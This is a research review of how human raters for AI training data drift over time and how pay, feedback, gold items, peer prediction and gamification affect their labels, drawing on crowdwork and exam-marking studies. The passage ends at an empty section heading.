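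Hata and colleagues measured workers' accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, a method that would normally miss a shift shared by the whole pool. To check for such a shift, they sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time, so the pool's standards hardly changed on questions with a clear answer.

The workers' sentences became more alike over time, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 82% to 78% in descriptions and from 61% to 54% in questions. About 7% of the people describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, relied on generic sentences that would fit almost any picture. These sentences were true, so the workers' accuracy stayed high. An expert who writes rubrics for months could similarly reuse criteria that are correct but don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

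Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether workers do only enough to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a pass mark of either 96% or 70% on attention checks, and showed only some of them their current rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant differences. But the pass mark affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the strict mark and could see their rating, 200 stopped after falling below it, while almost everyone under the lenient mark carried on. A developer who raises the pass mark may therefore see better labels because weaker raters have left, even if no individual rater has improved.

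Dropout may also make the main result look better than it is, because workers who were losing interest could leave before their hundredth task. The median worker in the image description group worked only about 23 hours in total, less than a full-time rater works in a week. The records show that people who choose their own hours can stay accurate on simple factual tasks for months, but they are weak evidence about raters who compare long medical answers every weekday.

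A worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy near the end with an average error of 3.4 points, half the error from assuming that everyone performs at the average. Hata and colleagues conclude that developers could use fewer gold items with people who start well. That may be sensible for photographs of zebras, but it would have failed with the worker in the earlier records who sorted 120 images almost perfectly before their accuracy collapsed. It is riskier still for preference labels, because a rater's preferences can change even if they remain careful.

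### The same items labelled twice

The most direct test of drift is to show a rater an old item again without saying so. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* used this test on the two raters who judged whether uses of a rhetorical construction were annoying. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One rater gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other to 67.

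Between them, the two raters changed 20% of their labels, but the changes had no clear direction and showed little sign of drift. One rater moved three items into the "annoying" category and four out of it, while the other moved two in and none out. If a rater's labels from March and June differ on a fifth of the items, the difference may therefore be only the rater's ordinary inconsistency. An analyst needs repeat labels from a shorter interval to distinguish that from drift.

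Each of these repeats came from the same batch as its original, so they could not have shown the second rater's jump in "annoying" labels between the two batches.

In a later set of uses from 2026 papers, the same rater's share of "annoying" labels fell back from 10.0% to 5.0%. The first rater's share rose to 17.9%, from about 11.5% in both earlier batches, and that rater had reported becoming more sensitive to the construction. The later set contained different items, which may explain part of the change. The average of the two raters moved by less than 2 points from the earlier batches, so a chart of the pool's average would have hidden most of the change in each rater's labels.

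### Decades of work on examination markers

Like contracted AI raters, exam markers get training and a shared mark scheme, then judge long answers for days or weeks while someone checks their work. Exam boards usually do this either by having a supervisor re-mark some of the answers or by mixing in answers that a senior examiner has already marked, which work like gold items.

Studies of whether markers become harsher have mixed results. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) summarises several. Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied a week of marking of 8,285 primary school pupils' writing and found that nine markers became harsher and one milder. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) followed 78 markers of English writing for several weeks and found them slightly harsher, on average, at the end. Myford and Wolfe (2009) used 28 check essays to follow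 101 markers of an American literature exam. A small proportion drifted significantly, some towards harshness and others towards leniency. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found no common direction of drift among markers of England's national curriculum tests, but individual markers varied considerably from one time to another.

Myford and Wolfe also found that when a marker was unstable, the cause was usually one odd check rather than a trend. If a board tests 100 perfectly steady markers at the usual 5% significance level, it will flag about five of them each time by chance. Dismissing a rater after one bad result will therefore often remove someone who hasn't changed.

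Drift can also bring markers closer to the correct mark. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, compares markers of the 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds in England with a panel of experts. On the shorter of two writing tasks, new markers began 0.9 of a mark too harsh and had become half a mark more lenient by the fifth check. Experienced markers began 0.4 of a mark too harsh and became a quarter of a mark more lenient. The longer task showed no significant trend. The markers knew that the board was monitoring them and could dismiss them for poor work, so they may have taken more care over the checks than over their ordinary marking.

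Rater drift can have a tiny effect on pupils' results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes scoring that was fairly stable in mathematics and grew slightly harsher on short English answers, with mixed results for essays. These changes moved pupils' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The company scores tests commercially, so it has an interest in reporting stability. The result is still plausible, because a pupil's total combines many answers and errors in different directions partly cancel, whereas a preference label from a single rater has no other ratings to offset its error.

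#### Harshness as a passing state

Exam research gives little support for the idea that a developer could measure each rater's harshness once and apply the same correction from then on. Baird and colleagues analysed marking in geography and psychology exams from 2009 to 2011 and found no drift within an exam season. Across years, a marker's harshness in one year moderately predicted their harshness in another in geography, but not significantly in psychology. However, differences between markers were small, which makes strong correlations unlikely even if each person's harshness is stable.

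A longer study, *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou, 2020), reached a similar conclusion. It followed markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' rating characteristics were not stable, and data from past years became less useful as the group's membership changed.

Corrections based on old measurements can therefore go out of date. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (2009) tested such corrections on an American medical licensing exam and found that their usefulness may fall substantially within months. Suppose a rater is 5 points too harsh in March, so the developer adds 5 points to that rater's scores. If the rater has returned to normal by June, the correction makes the scores 5 points too high.

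#### Checks and feedback

On-screen marking lets exam boards watch markers continuously. As Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues (2013) explain in *A review of literature on marking reliability research*, a board can detect a marker whose accuracy changes, then retrain them or give their work to others.

There is little evidence that feedback itself prevents drift. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) measured markers' severity over five periods while giving feedback to table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on. The markers drifted towards the group's average. Feedback may have caused this, but harsh markers could also have become more lenient after talking to colleagues, or only appeared to because chance made them look harsher than they were in the first period. The group's average isn't necessarily correct either. The Bristol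 data have a similar problem because every marker went through the checks.

How a supervisor checks marks also affects how much drift the board finds. Baird and colleagues describe an earlier study in which supervisors disagreed with markers significantly less when they could see the original marks. A senior reviewer who spot-checks preference labels with the rater's verdict on the screen will probably underestimate drift for the same reason. In the same earlier study, people who trained together also came to mark with similar harshness, even though the correct marks came from a central source. Baird and colleagues found little or no such effect in their own data, where almost all the training was online. A vendor that trains raters in small teams should still compare the teams.

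Testing organisations often re-score a sample of old answers to compare one year with the next, a practice called trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes samples with equal numbers of answers from each score level, and others that keep the original proportions. The choice of sample matters because if an analyst re-scores only the answers that got top marks, some of those will have been scored too high by chance the first time, and the second round will look harsher even if no marker has changed.

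### Criteria that change as people see more answers

People who grade AI output often work out what they want while grading, whereas exam boards usually write the mark scheme before marking starts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. They watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic tests. The participants graded a language model's attempts to extract names and other entities from tweets, marking each output good or bad.

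Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two of the five, for example, had a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke it. After seeing how often the model came close, they wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Others realised that "no hashtags" could mean either dropping the # from "#Nike" or leaving out Nike altogether.

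One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, just to be consistent with earlier grades. This complicates the use of hidden repeats, because raters score better on them by sticking to a standard they have abandoned, even though a changed label may mean they have learned something.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because criteria depend partly on which outputs people happen to see. They compare graders to courts, which keep meeting cases that the law didn't foresee. Their study can't establish this, because it involved only nine people on an unfamiliar task, and some stopped after 10 grades. The researchers acknowledge that another hour or two might have settled the criteria. Contracted raters also start from long guidelines that someone else wrote, so they should have less to work out themselves.

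The argument is stronger when the model changes. A new model can fail in ways that the guidelines don't mention, and raters must then decide for themselves how much those failures matter. The mix of good and bad answers may also affect their judgments. The researchers who studied annoying constructions kept some older papers in their second batch because earlier research had found that how common a category is in a sample can change how readily people apply it. If raters widen their idea of a bad answer as bad answers become rare, a steadily improving model could keep getting the same share of bad grades.

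Revised guidelines cause a related problem when a developer merges old and new labels. Suppose the developer tells raters halfway through a project to penalise invented sources heavily. In pairs where the better-written answer contains an invented source, raters choose that answer 80% of the time before the change and 20% afterwards. If each period supplies half the labels, that answer has a 50% win rate in the merged data, and the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, which raters didn't believe under either version of the guidelines.

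To avoid this, the developer needs to record which version of the guidelines each label followed, and either drop the outdated labels or collect new ones for those pairs. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers similarly adjust their rubrics as they see more students' work and then regrade the earlier assignments.

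## Experiments on pay, meaning and effort

A vendor can count a rater's finished comparisons far more easily than it can tell whether the rater checked the facts. Economists and psychologists both expect the way raters are paid to affect this checking, but for different reasons.

In the economic account, people dislike effort and put it where it earns them the most. Suppose a careful comparison takes six minutes and a careless one takes two. At $2 per comparison, careful work earns $20 an hour and careless work earns $60. Hourly pay removes this reason to rush, but it also gives people less reason to keep up their pace.

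The psychological account draws on self-determination theory. A reward that feels like control reduces people's autonomy, which lowers their interest in the task. Researchers call this loss of interest crowding out.

One formula can express both accounts. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, assume that a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

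p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is a bonus, and the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses at how likely work of that quality is to earn each one. c(q) is the burden of the effort, minus any enjoyment. In the economic account, c(q) stays the same when the pay changes, whereas crowding out means that the reward raises c(q).

For example, suppose that checking a dose takes 50 cents' worth of effort from our imaginary rater, Marta, but gives her 60 cents' worth of satisfaction, so she checks without a bonus. The vendor then offers her 5 cents per check, and this feels so controlling that her satisfaction halves. The bonus and her remaining satisfaction are together worth 35 cents to her, less than the effort, so she stops. A 40-cent bonus would get her checking again, but if the vendor later withdrew it and her old satisfaction didn't return, she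 would stop permanently.

Both accounts predict careless work when a vendor pays per item and doesn't check it. Their predictions differ about small bonuses for quality, which can do harm only if satisfaction depends on pay, and about what happens after a bonus ends.

### Crowding out in the laboratory

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from nursery children who already liked drawing. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) promised some of them a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children could play with whatever they liked, with no rewards on offer. Those promised a certificate in the first session spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% to 18% in the other two groups. The drawings they had made in the first session were also slightly worse, as Santy, Bhattacharya and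 colleagues (2025) recount in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far this result generalises. Cameron and Pierce (1994) pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do little harm overall. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 and disagreed, finding that promised rewards such as money or prizes reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task. The reduction was 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part, 0.36 for finishing and 0.28 for doing well. Praise increased voluntary time by 0.33 standard deviations.

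One objection from Deci and colleagues was that the earlier analysis had included dull tasks, where people had no interest to lose. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) then analysed dull and interesting tasks separately, in 145 experiments. On dull tasks, rewards increased the time people later spent on them voluntarily. On interesting tasks, promised rewards did harm if they depended only loosely on performance, but not if they depended on how well people did. The two sides therefore agree that promising rewards simply for taking part in an enjoyable task does harm. They still disagree about rewards for good performance, which are the kind a developer would use to improve labels.

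These experiments mostly measure what people do after the reward ends. That is useful to a school that gives prizes for reading and wants children to read at home, but an AI developer needs to know how carefully raters work while they are still being paid. The drawings give a little evidence on this, but they differed only slightly in quality.

### Higher pay and bonuses for quality

Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk different amounts for puzzles, such as putting images in order or finding words in a jumble of letters. Workers who were paid more completed more puzzles but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, because the workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more and so felt no better paid.

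The payment scheme made more difference than the pay rate. Workers put in more effort when they were on a quota and paid only after finishing a whole bundle of puzzles than when they were paid for each puzzle.

Ho and colleagues found that higher pay can improve quality. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into articles of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to find them. They randomly offered workers no bonus, an unconditional extra dollar, or an extra dollar for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Workers offered either bonus found about 1.3 more mistakes than those offered none. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about half the workers earned it. Average pay was $0.97 per person, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus.

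Ho and colleagues suggest that an unconditional dollar leads to better work because workers never quite believe pay is unconditional. Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, and rejections make it harder to get other tasks. To test this explanation, the researchers told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their base pay. Among workers with no bonus, those given the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

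Contracted raters know that a vendor can drop them, so a flat hourly wage probably gives them a similar reason to be careful. Higher pay strengthens that reason by making the job more worth keeping. But it motivates raters to maintain only the kinds of quality they think the vendor can detect.

Further trials of the proofreading task varied the terms of the bonus:

- **Size.** A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference. Across the range of bonuses, each extra dollar went with 1.4 more mistakes found, and the gains shrank as the bonus grew.
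- **Pass mark.** A dollar for finding 25% or 75% of what others found gave similar gains, though the 25% result was only marginally significant. Requiring 100% gave no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up.
- **Wording.** Workers who had to find "25%" of what others found did much better than those who had to find 5 mistakes, by 1.9 mistakes on average. With 20 mistakes in the text, the two targets were almost the same, but the workers didn't know that.

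The result for the 5-cent bonus fits both accounts, since the bonus may not have been worth the effort, or it may have reduced workers' interest in the task as much as the money motivated them. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini that supports the second account, crowding out. Students who got a very small bonus for correct answers to IQ questions did worse than students who got none. The proofreading trial found no such harm.

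Bonuses also worked when people had to say whether pairs of images were identical. Workers who could earn a dollar for getting 80% right did better than every other group, including those who received the same dollar unconditionally. But bonuses had no clear effect on two transcription tasks. Workers copying handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Workers transcribing heavily accented speech were only 75.4% accurate, but they seem to have been unable to do better, in which case a developer would need to train people or hire different ones.

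Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if trying harder produces better work. They suggest running a small pilot at a fixed rate and checking whether people who take longer do better. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, while in the transcription tasks time and accuracy were unrelated. The pilot costs little, but it compares different people. A slow worker may be careful or struggling, so finding no link between time and quality doesn't prove that effort is useless.

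Comparing AI answers probably combines tasks that improve with effort and tasks that don't. Effort clearly helps a rater look up a dose, but it may not help them decide which of two jokes is funnier. De Langis and colleagues watched raters read and found no sign that slower reading made their labels better. In *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments*, the studies in which higher pay improved the work all used tasks with answers that researchers could check. A bonus for judgments of taste would need some other measure of quality.

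*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. A penalty for disagreeing with others also helped, according to Ho and colleagues, but the other three performance payments didn't clearly beat the control. So few schemes may have worked because the bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30. About 14 comparisons also carry a roughly even chance of at least one false positive unless the analysis corrects for it.

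### Telling workers what the work is for

If interest in the work matters, a developer might increase it by explaining what the work is for. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) tested this with 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, who clicked on the centres of cells in medical images and didn't know they were in an experiment. One group was told that it was marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and was thanked for its work. A control group marked "objects of interest" with no explanation. A third group also got no explanation and was told that its work would be discarded.

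| | Told the purpose | No explanation | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked very precisely, average per worker | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Knowing the purpose led more people to start and to continue, but it didn't clearly improve their accuracy. In the main analysis, which counts every image equally, the gain was 0.7 percentage points and could easily be chance. Discarding the work lowered accuracy by 7.2 points in the same analysis but had no clear effect on how much work people did.

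The 7.2-point gap is about twice the gap between the workers' averages in the table. An analysis that counts images equally gives more weight to people who labelled many of them, so those who labelled the most probably became the most careless when nobody would use their work. The true effect may be larger, because more people left that group before labelling anything, and Chandler and Kapelner presume they would have done poor work.

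This is weak evidence for crowding out, because workers who know that nobody will check have no financial reason to be careful, so the economic account predicts the same decline. When asked afterwards, people in the discarded-work group didn't find the task significantly less meaningful than the control group did. A paid rater who gets no feedback for months may likewise become careless, either because the work feels pointless or because mistakes seem to have no consequences.

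Chandler and Kapelner also report that people who knew the purpose worked for less, $1.34 an hour compared with $1.41 in the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the payment scheme could have caused it. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9, and so on down to 2 cents, so anyone who kept going earned less per image.

Precision was 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth, but this isn't clear evidence of fatigue, because pay under the same scheme had fallen to 2 cents by then. The people who kept working at that rate may also have been the ones who worked fast and carelessly from the start.

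### Volunteers and three ways of paying for the same work

Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project, asks volunteers to look for planets in graphs of a star's brightness. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks some of the light, causing a small dip in the graph. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, gave graphs that volunteers had already examined to workers on Mechanical Turk. The researchers knew the correct answers for 250 graphs because the project's team had added artificial dips to real data.

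Researchers randomly assigned workers to be paid for each dip they marked, each graph they finished or each minute they worked. None of the payments depended on accuracy. Precautions against abuse included a minimum of five seconds per graph and a maximum of eight marks. After a pilot, the researchers adjusted the rates so that all three groups would earn similar amounts. In the main trial, 356 workers examined more than 17,000 graphs.

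| Payment | Earnings per hour | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28.0 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21.4 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 34.7 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| None (volunteers) | – | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Each group did more of what it was paid for. People paid per mark made 41% more marks than those paid by the minute, but a smaller share of their marks were correct. People paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips, especially faint ones. People paid by the minute took 62% longer on each graph than those paid per graph. They were inactive about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for those paid per graph, but even excluding inactive time, they spent about 50% longer on each graph.

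People paid per mark drew about two boxes per graph on average, although there was no check on accuracy and the simplest economic account would predict that they'd draw eight. Many workers said they had stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some feared a rejection, and others seem to have wanted to do the job properly. Mao and colleagues suspect that being paid per mark also makes people honestly "see" more dips in an ambiguous graph.

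If that is right, a vendor should be careful about paying experts for each flaw they find in an answer or each criterion they add to a rubric, because the experts could include more doubtful flaws or criteria without intending to cheat.

Better labels also cost more. At these speeds, a graph cost about 4.6 cents when workers were paid by the minute and 3.3 cents when they were paid per graph. For the same money, a project could get five opinions from people paid by the minute or seven from people paid per graph. The extra opinions may make up for the lower quality if mistakes are independent, but they won't if everyone rushes and misses the same faint dips.

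Piece rates can work well when poor work is easy to see. Mao and colleagues cite a study by Lazear of a company that fitted car windscreens, which became 44% more productive after switching from hourly pay to pay per windscreen, under a policy that discouraged shoddy work. Careless rating is harder to spot than a leaking windscreen, because a preference label looks the same even if the rater skipped the last paragraph.

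The comparison with volunteers is less reliable because the volunteers selected themselves. They also used a different interface and may have spent some of their 50 seconds on additional questions. Overall, they were about as accurate as the paid workers. They made more false marks on easy graphs than people paid by the minute or per graph, but their accuracy fell less as the graphs got harder, perhaps because some were experienced amateur astronomers. Paid workers can evidently match volunteers on a difficult task, even though paid workers in the Louisiana wetland study fell far behind.

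The sessions were short, with medians between 9 and 18 minutes and a limit of one hour. Hourly pay might work less well over an eight-hour shift, because a tired rater can slow down without losing money.

### Do pay and small tasks ruin quality?

Santy and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting human data gradually destroys its quality. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People begin with a mixture of interest and financial motives. Over time, pay crowds out the interest, and platforms respond with more rewards and tighter control, which crowd out still more.
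2. To get more data faster, platforms split the work into small, repetitive tasks. Workers lose sight of its purpose.
3. Workers who no longer care take shortcuts, such as having a chatbot do the task. Nobody can easily tell a considered label from a rushed one, so quality declines unnoticed.

They conclude that developers should rely mainly on intrinsic motivation and use pay sparingly, and they suggest games as one way of doing this.

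Pay can displace interest in a task only if the worker had some to begin with. Chandler and Kapelner cite a survey in which 41% of American workers on Mechanical Turk and 20% of Indian ones said they did tasks because they were fun. Most workers in both groups didn't give this reason, and the experiments suggest that rewards do no harm on dull tasks. Crowding out may be a greater danger with experts. For example, a doctor who agrees to grade medical answers may start out curious about the models and worried about patients, and can lose both of these motives.

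The best long-term records only partly support Santy and colleagues' claim that interest fades over time. The crowd workers Hata and colleagues followed stayed accurate despite small tasks and piece rates, although the least interested may have left early. Their sentences became more repetitive, which could mean they had lost interest or had found an efficient routine.

Santy and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people produce valuable material without pay. Those people choose their own subjects, whereas raters may have to compare hundreds of pairs of answers on a subject they didn't choose. Klie and colleagues asked volunteers to label a text dataset, but the volunteers completed only a small part of it.

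The link between small tasks and lost purpose is plausible but barely tested. Chandler and Kapelner's experiment comes closest, but it didn't vary the size of the task. It found that explaining the purpose of the work increased the amount people did more than their accuracy. Santy and colleagues also cite Mason and Watts's result on quotas, but a quota changes when people get paid without making each task any larger.

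Santy and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers use language models to finish tasks. The economic account explains this as well as lost interest does, because a chatbot reduces the effort of finishing an item while the pay stays the same. The evidence therefore doesn't show that workers have lost interest.

A deeper difficulty is that Santy and colleagues define quality mainly as naturalness, or how people behave when they aren't responding to artificial incentives. This makes paid data worse almost by definition. Naturalness may be the right aim for a developer who wants examples of ordinary conversation. But a developer who wants raters to look up every dose in a chatbot's answer is asking for unnatural behaviour, since few readers would do that on their own.

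Sufficiently large bonuses improved proofreading and image comparison, which contradicts the strong version of the argument, that paying for quality tends to backfire. A weaker version, that months of repetitive and closely controlled work reduce the care that nobody measures, could still be true, but none of the experiments lasted long enough to test it.

### Paying preference raters for correct gold items

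Recent proposals apply the economic account to preference labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that raters mean well but will label at random, without effort, if nobody monitors them, and studies how to monitor and pay them. Assuming that careless labels are random is optimistic, because careless raters may instead favor longer answers, which does more damage than random errors.

The simplest scheme pays a bonus to raters who answer hidden gold items correctly. Honest effort pays if

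bonus × (chance of passing with care − chance of passing without care) > cost of the extra effort

Suppose careful work on a batch costs a rater $6 in extra time and effort. Careful raters get each gold item right 90% of the time, and raters who guess get it right 50% of the time.

| Rule for the bonus | Careful raters who pass | Guessers who pass | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item, correct | 90% | 50% | $15.00 |
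| 2 items, both correct | 81% | 25% | $10.71 |
| 3 items, all correct | 73% | 13% | $9.93 |
| 10 items, all correct | 35% | 0.1% | $17.26 |
| 10 items, at least 8 correct | 93% | 5% | $6.86 |

Adding gold items helps at first, but if raters must get ten out of ten right to earn the bonus, most of the careful ones fail, and the bonus has to be much larger to compensate. Something similar may have happened when Ho and colleagues asked workers to find 100% of the mistakes. A longer test that allows some errors works much better.

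*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tried a bonus of this kind with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each rater judged seven ordinary comparisons and two gold items, and earned the bonus only if both gold answers were correct. For half the raters, the gold items were real comparisons. For the other half, the text of the gold items included an instruction to select a particular response in order to receive the bonus.

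In both groups, raters who passed were more accurate on the ordinary comparisons than those who failed. The real gold items separated careful from careless raters better than the items containing an instruction, probably because someone can spot an instruction without judging either answer. The trial shows that gold items can identify good raters, but because all 90 raters could earn a bonus, it can't show whether the money made anyone more careful. With only two gold items, a guesser would pass a quarter of the time.

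Raters can also pass the gold items without being careful overall. If they recognise these items, perhaps because they repeat or have unusually obvious answers, they can save their effort for them. Raters can also compare notes, and during the pilot for the planet-finding study, workers discussed the task and their pay on public forums within days. A rater could even paste every comparison into a chatbot, which would probably get the clear-cut gold items right, and the developer would then be paying human rates for AI labels.

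### Paying for agreement

Many preference questions can't be used as gold items because they have no single correct answer. Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty on such questions by comparing each rater's labels with those of other raters.

The crudest version pays raters whenever they agree with another rater. If 65% of raters prefer a long answer, a rater who prefers the short one will be paid 35% of the time for telling the truth and 65% of the time for lying. The scheme therefore discourages raters from reporting minority views that a developer may want to learn about. For the same reason, Shaw and colleagues' best scheme, which rewarded people for anticipating their peers' answers, suits questions of fact better than questions of taste.

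A better version subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

score = agreement on the same comparison − agreement on different comparisons

Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time, make independent mistakes, and the correct answer is on the left half the time. Their answers match 68% of the time on the same comparison and 50% of the time on unrelated ones, so their score is the difference, 0.18. A rater who always clicks left, or who guesses, scores 0. Raters benefit from honest effort if raising their score from 0 to 0.18 is worth more to them than avoiding the effort.

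This result depends on the other raters being honest. Suppose the longer answer is correct 60% of the time. A rater who always picks it while everyone else works honestly scores only 0.06. But if everyone always picks it, they agree on every comparison and the score rises to 0.50, nearly three times the score for honest work. Even without conspiring, tired raters who all started to favour length would earn more as their labels got worse. Schemes that use only the raters' own labels can't detect when raters agree because they are all taking the same shortcut, so a developer would still need some gold items.

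Bonuses with a pass mark can also reward dishonest rating. Under most peer prediction schemes, honesty gives the highest average score, which is enough to encourage it if pay rises in proportion to the score. But suppose the vendor pays a bonus only for a score of 8 or more out of 10. An honest rater always scores 6 or 7, while a risky strategy scores 10 three times in ten and 2 otherwise. The honest rater has the higher average but never gets the bonus.

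In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stricter standard, under which honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given pass mark as any other strategy would. They found that no existing scheme naturally met this standard without strong assumptions. Their own scheme, enforced agreement, meets it when there are two possible answers, as in a simple preference label.

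Some raters may care less about the money than about how the model will behave. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how such raters could misreport their preferences to influence the model. It cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences much like a Borda count, a voting method that, with three answers, gives 2 points to a voter's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the last.

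Suppose three raters rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. If everyone is honest, B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer A falsely put B last, B drops to 6 points and A wins.

Researchers have proposed payment rules that remove the benefit of such tactics, often by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the effect their reports have on everyone else. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that making honesty the best strategy can reduce the quality of the final model. That loss is easier to justify when a developer consults groups with a stake in the model's politics than when it hires contractors to compare answers about spreadsheets.

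## Points, badges and leaderboards: gains and side effects

Developers can also reward raters with points, badges and places on a leaderboard, which cost almost nothing. Gamification means adding such features to a task that isn't a game, while leaving the task itself the same. Some researchers go further and build a game whose moves produce the data they want, and the game's rules then largely determine what kind of data the players produce.

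The ESP Game, introduced in 2004, is the best-known purpose-built example. Two strangers see the same picture but can't communicate. Each types words that might describe it, and they score when both have typed the same word. For a photograph of a whippet on a beach, one player might type "sand", "sea" and "dog", and the other "whippet" and "dog". "Dog" then becomes a label for the picture. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, because two people who can't talk will rarely type the same word unless it describes what they both see. As Santy and colleagues recount, thousands of players produced millions of labels this way and helped start Google's image search.

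The matching rule also affects which words the game collects. Players do best by guessing what a stranger will type, so someone who recognises a whippet has a reason to type "dog" anyway. If nine players in ten would type "dog" and one in ten "whippet", "dog" is nine times as likely to match a partner's word. Paying raters for agreement similarly gives them a reason to submit the answer they expect from others, even when they know a more precise one.

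For *The KIT Motion-Language Dataset* (2016), volunteers described human movements in words on a website that ranked them by how many descriptions they had submitted. The site also gave them titles as they progressed, starting with "Research Assistant" after ten descriptions. The researchers believed that the ranking and titles kept people going, but found the benefit hard to quantify. On a leaderboard like this, someone who writes thirty hasty descriptions ranks above someone who writes ten careful ones.

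### More labels, but not always better ones

Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements*, tested points, levels and leaderboards separately on people who were tagging images online. With each feature, people produced more tags than a control group, but not better ones. Levels and leaderboards had the largest effects. None of the three significantly changed people's intrinsic motivation or how competent they felt. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that points crowd out interest, though an online experiment can't show what months of points would do.

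An earlier experiment by Mekler's group did find better quality: people who saw game features submitted a smaller share of nonsensical tags, such as "the", according to Gamification Research's *Gamification Absolved?* (2014). Avoiding nonsensical tags is a low standard, but *Measuring the Effect of "Bottom-Up" Gamification* also cites a study by Feyisetan and colleagues in which points, badges, levels and leaderboards made paid image labelling cheaper and more accurate. Game features don't necessarily harm label quality, but developers can't rely on them to improve it.

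*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) describes a study of students who earned an hourly wage, as many AI raters do. In seven sessions, 22 people sorted webcam pictures of Mount Fuji by how clearly the mountain was visible. In some sessions, they could see a leaderboard and the group's progress along a mountain path. The closest comparison is between two remote sessions.

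| | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 8 | 7 |
| Median active time | 118 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Labels per active hour | 397 | 415 |
| Exact agreement with reference labels | 50% | 51% |

Labellers worked longer in the session with a leaderboard display, which Bible and colleagues see as a promising sign. That session also lasted longer (4.1 hours, compared with 2.9), and the median labeller was active for a smaller share of it (48%, compared with 55%), so the extra working time may have had nothing to do with the leaderboard. The researchers didn't assign people to sessions at random or record who looked at the display, and they don't claim that it caused the difference.

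Their reference labels also illustrate a problem with scoring subjective work. The one person who set them changed 54% of the labels when judging 232 of the pictures again three months later. A leaderboard based on exact agreement would therefore have ranked people partly by luck. Agreement rose to about 90% when the researchers merged the categories into "good" and "poor".

### Contests that reward accuracy

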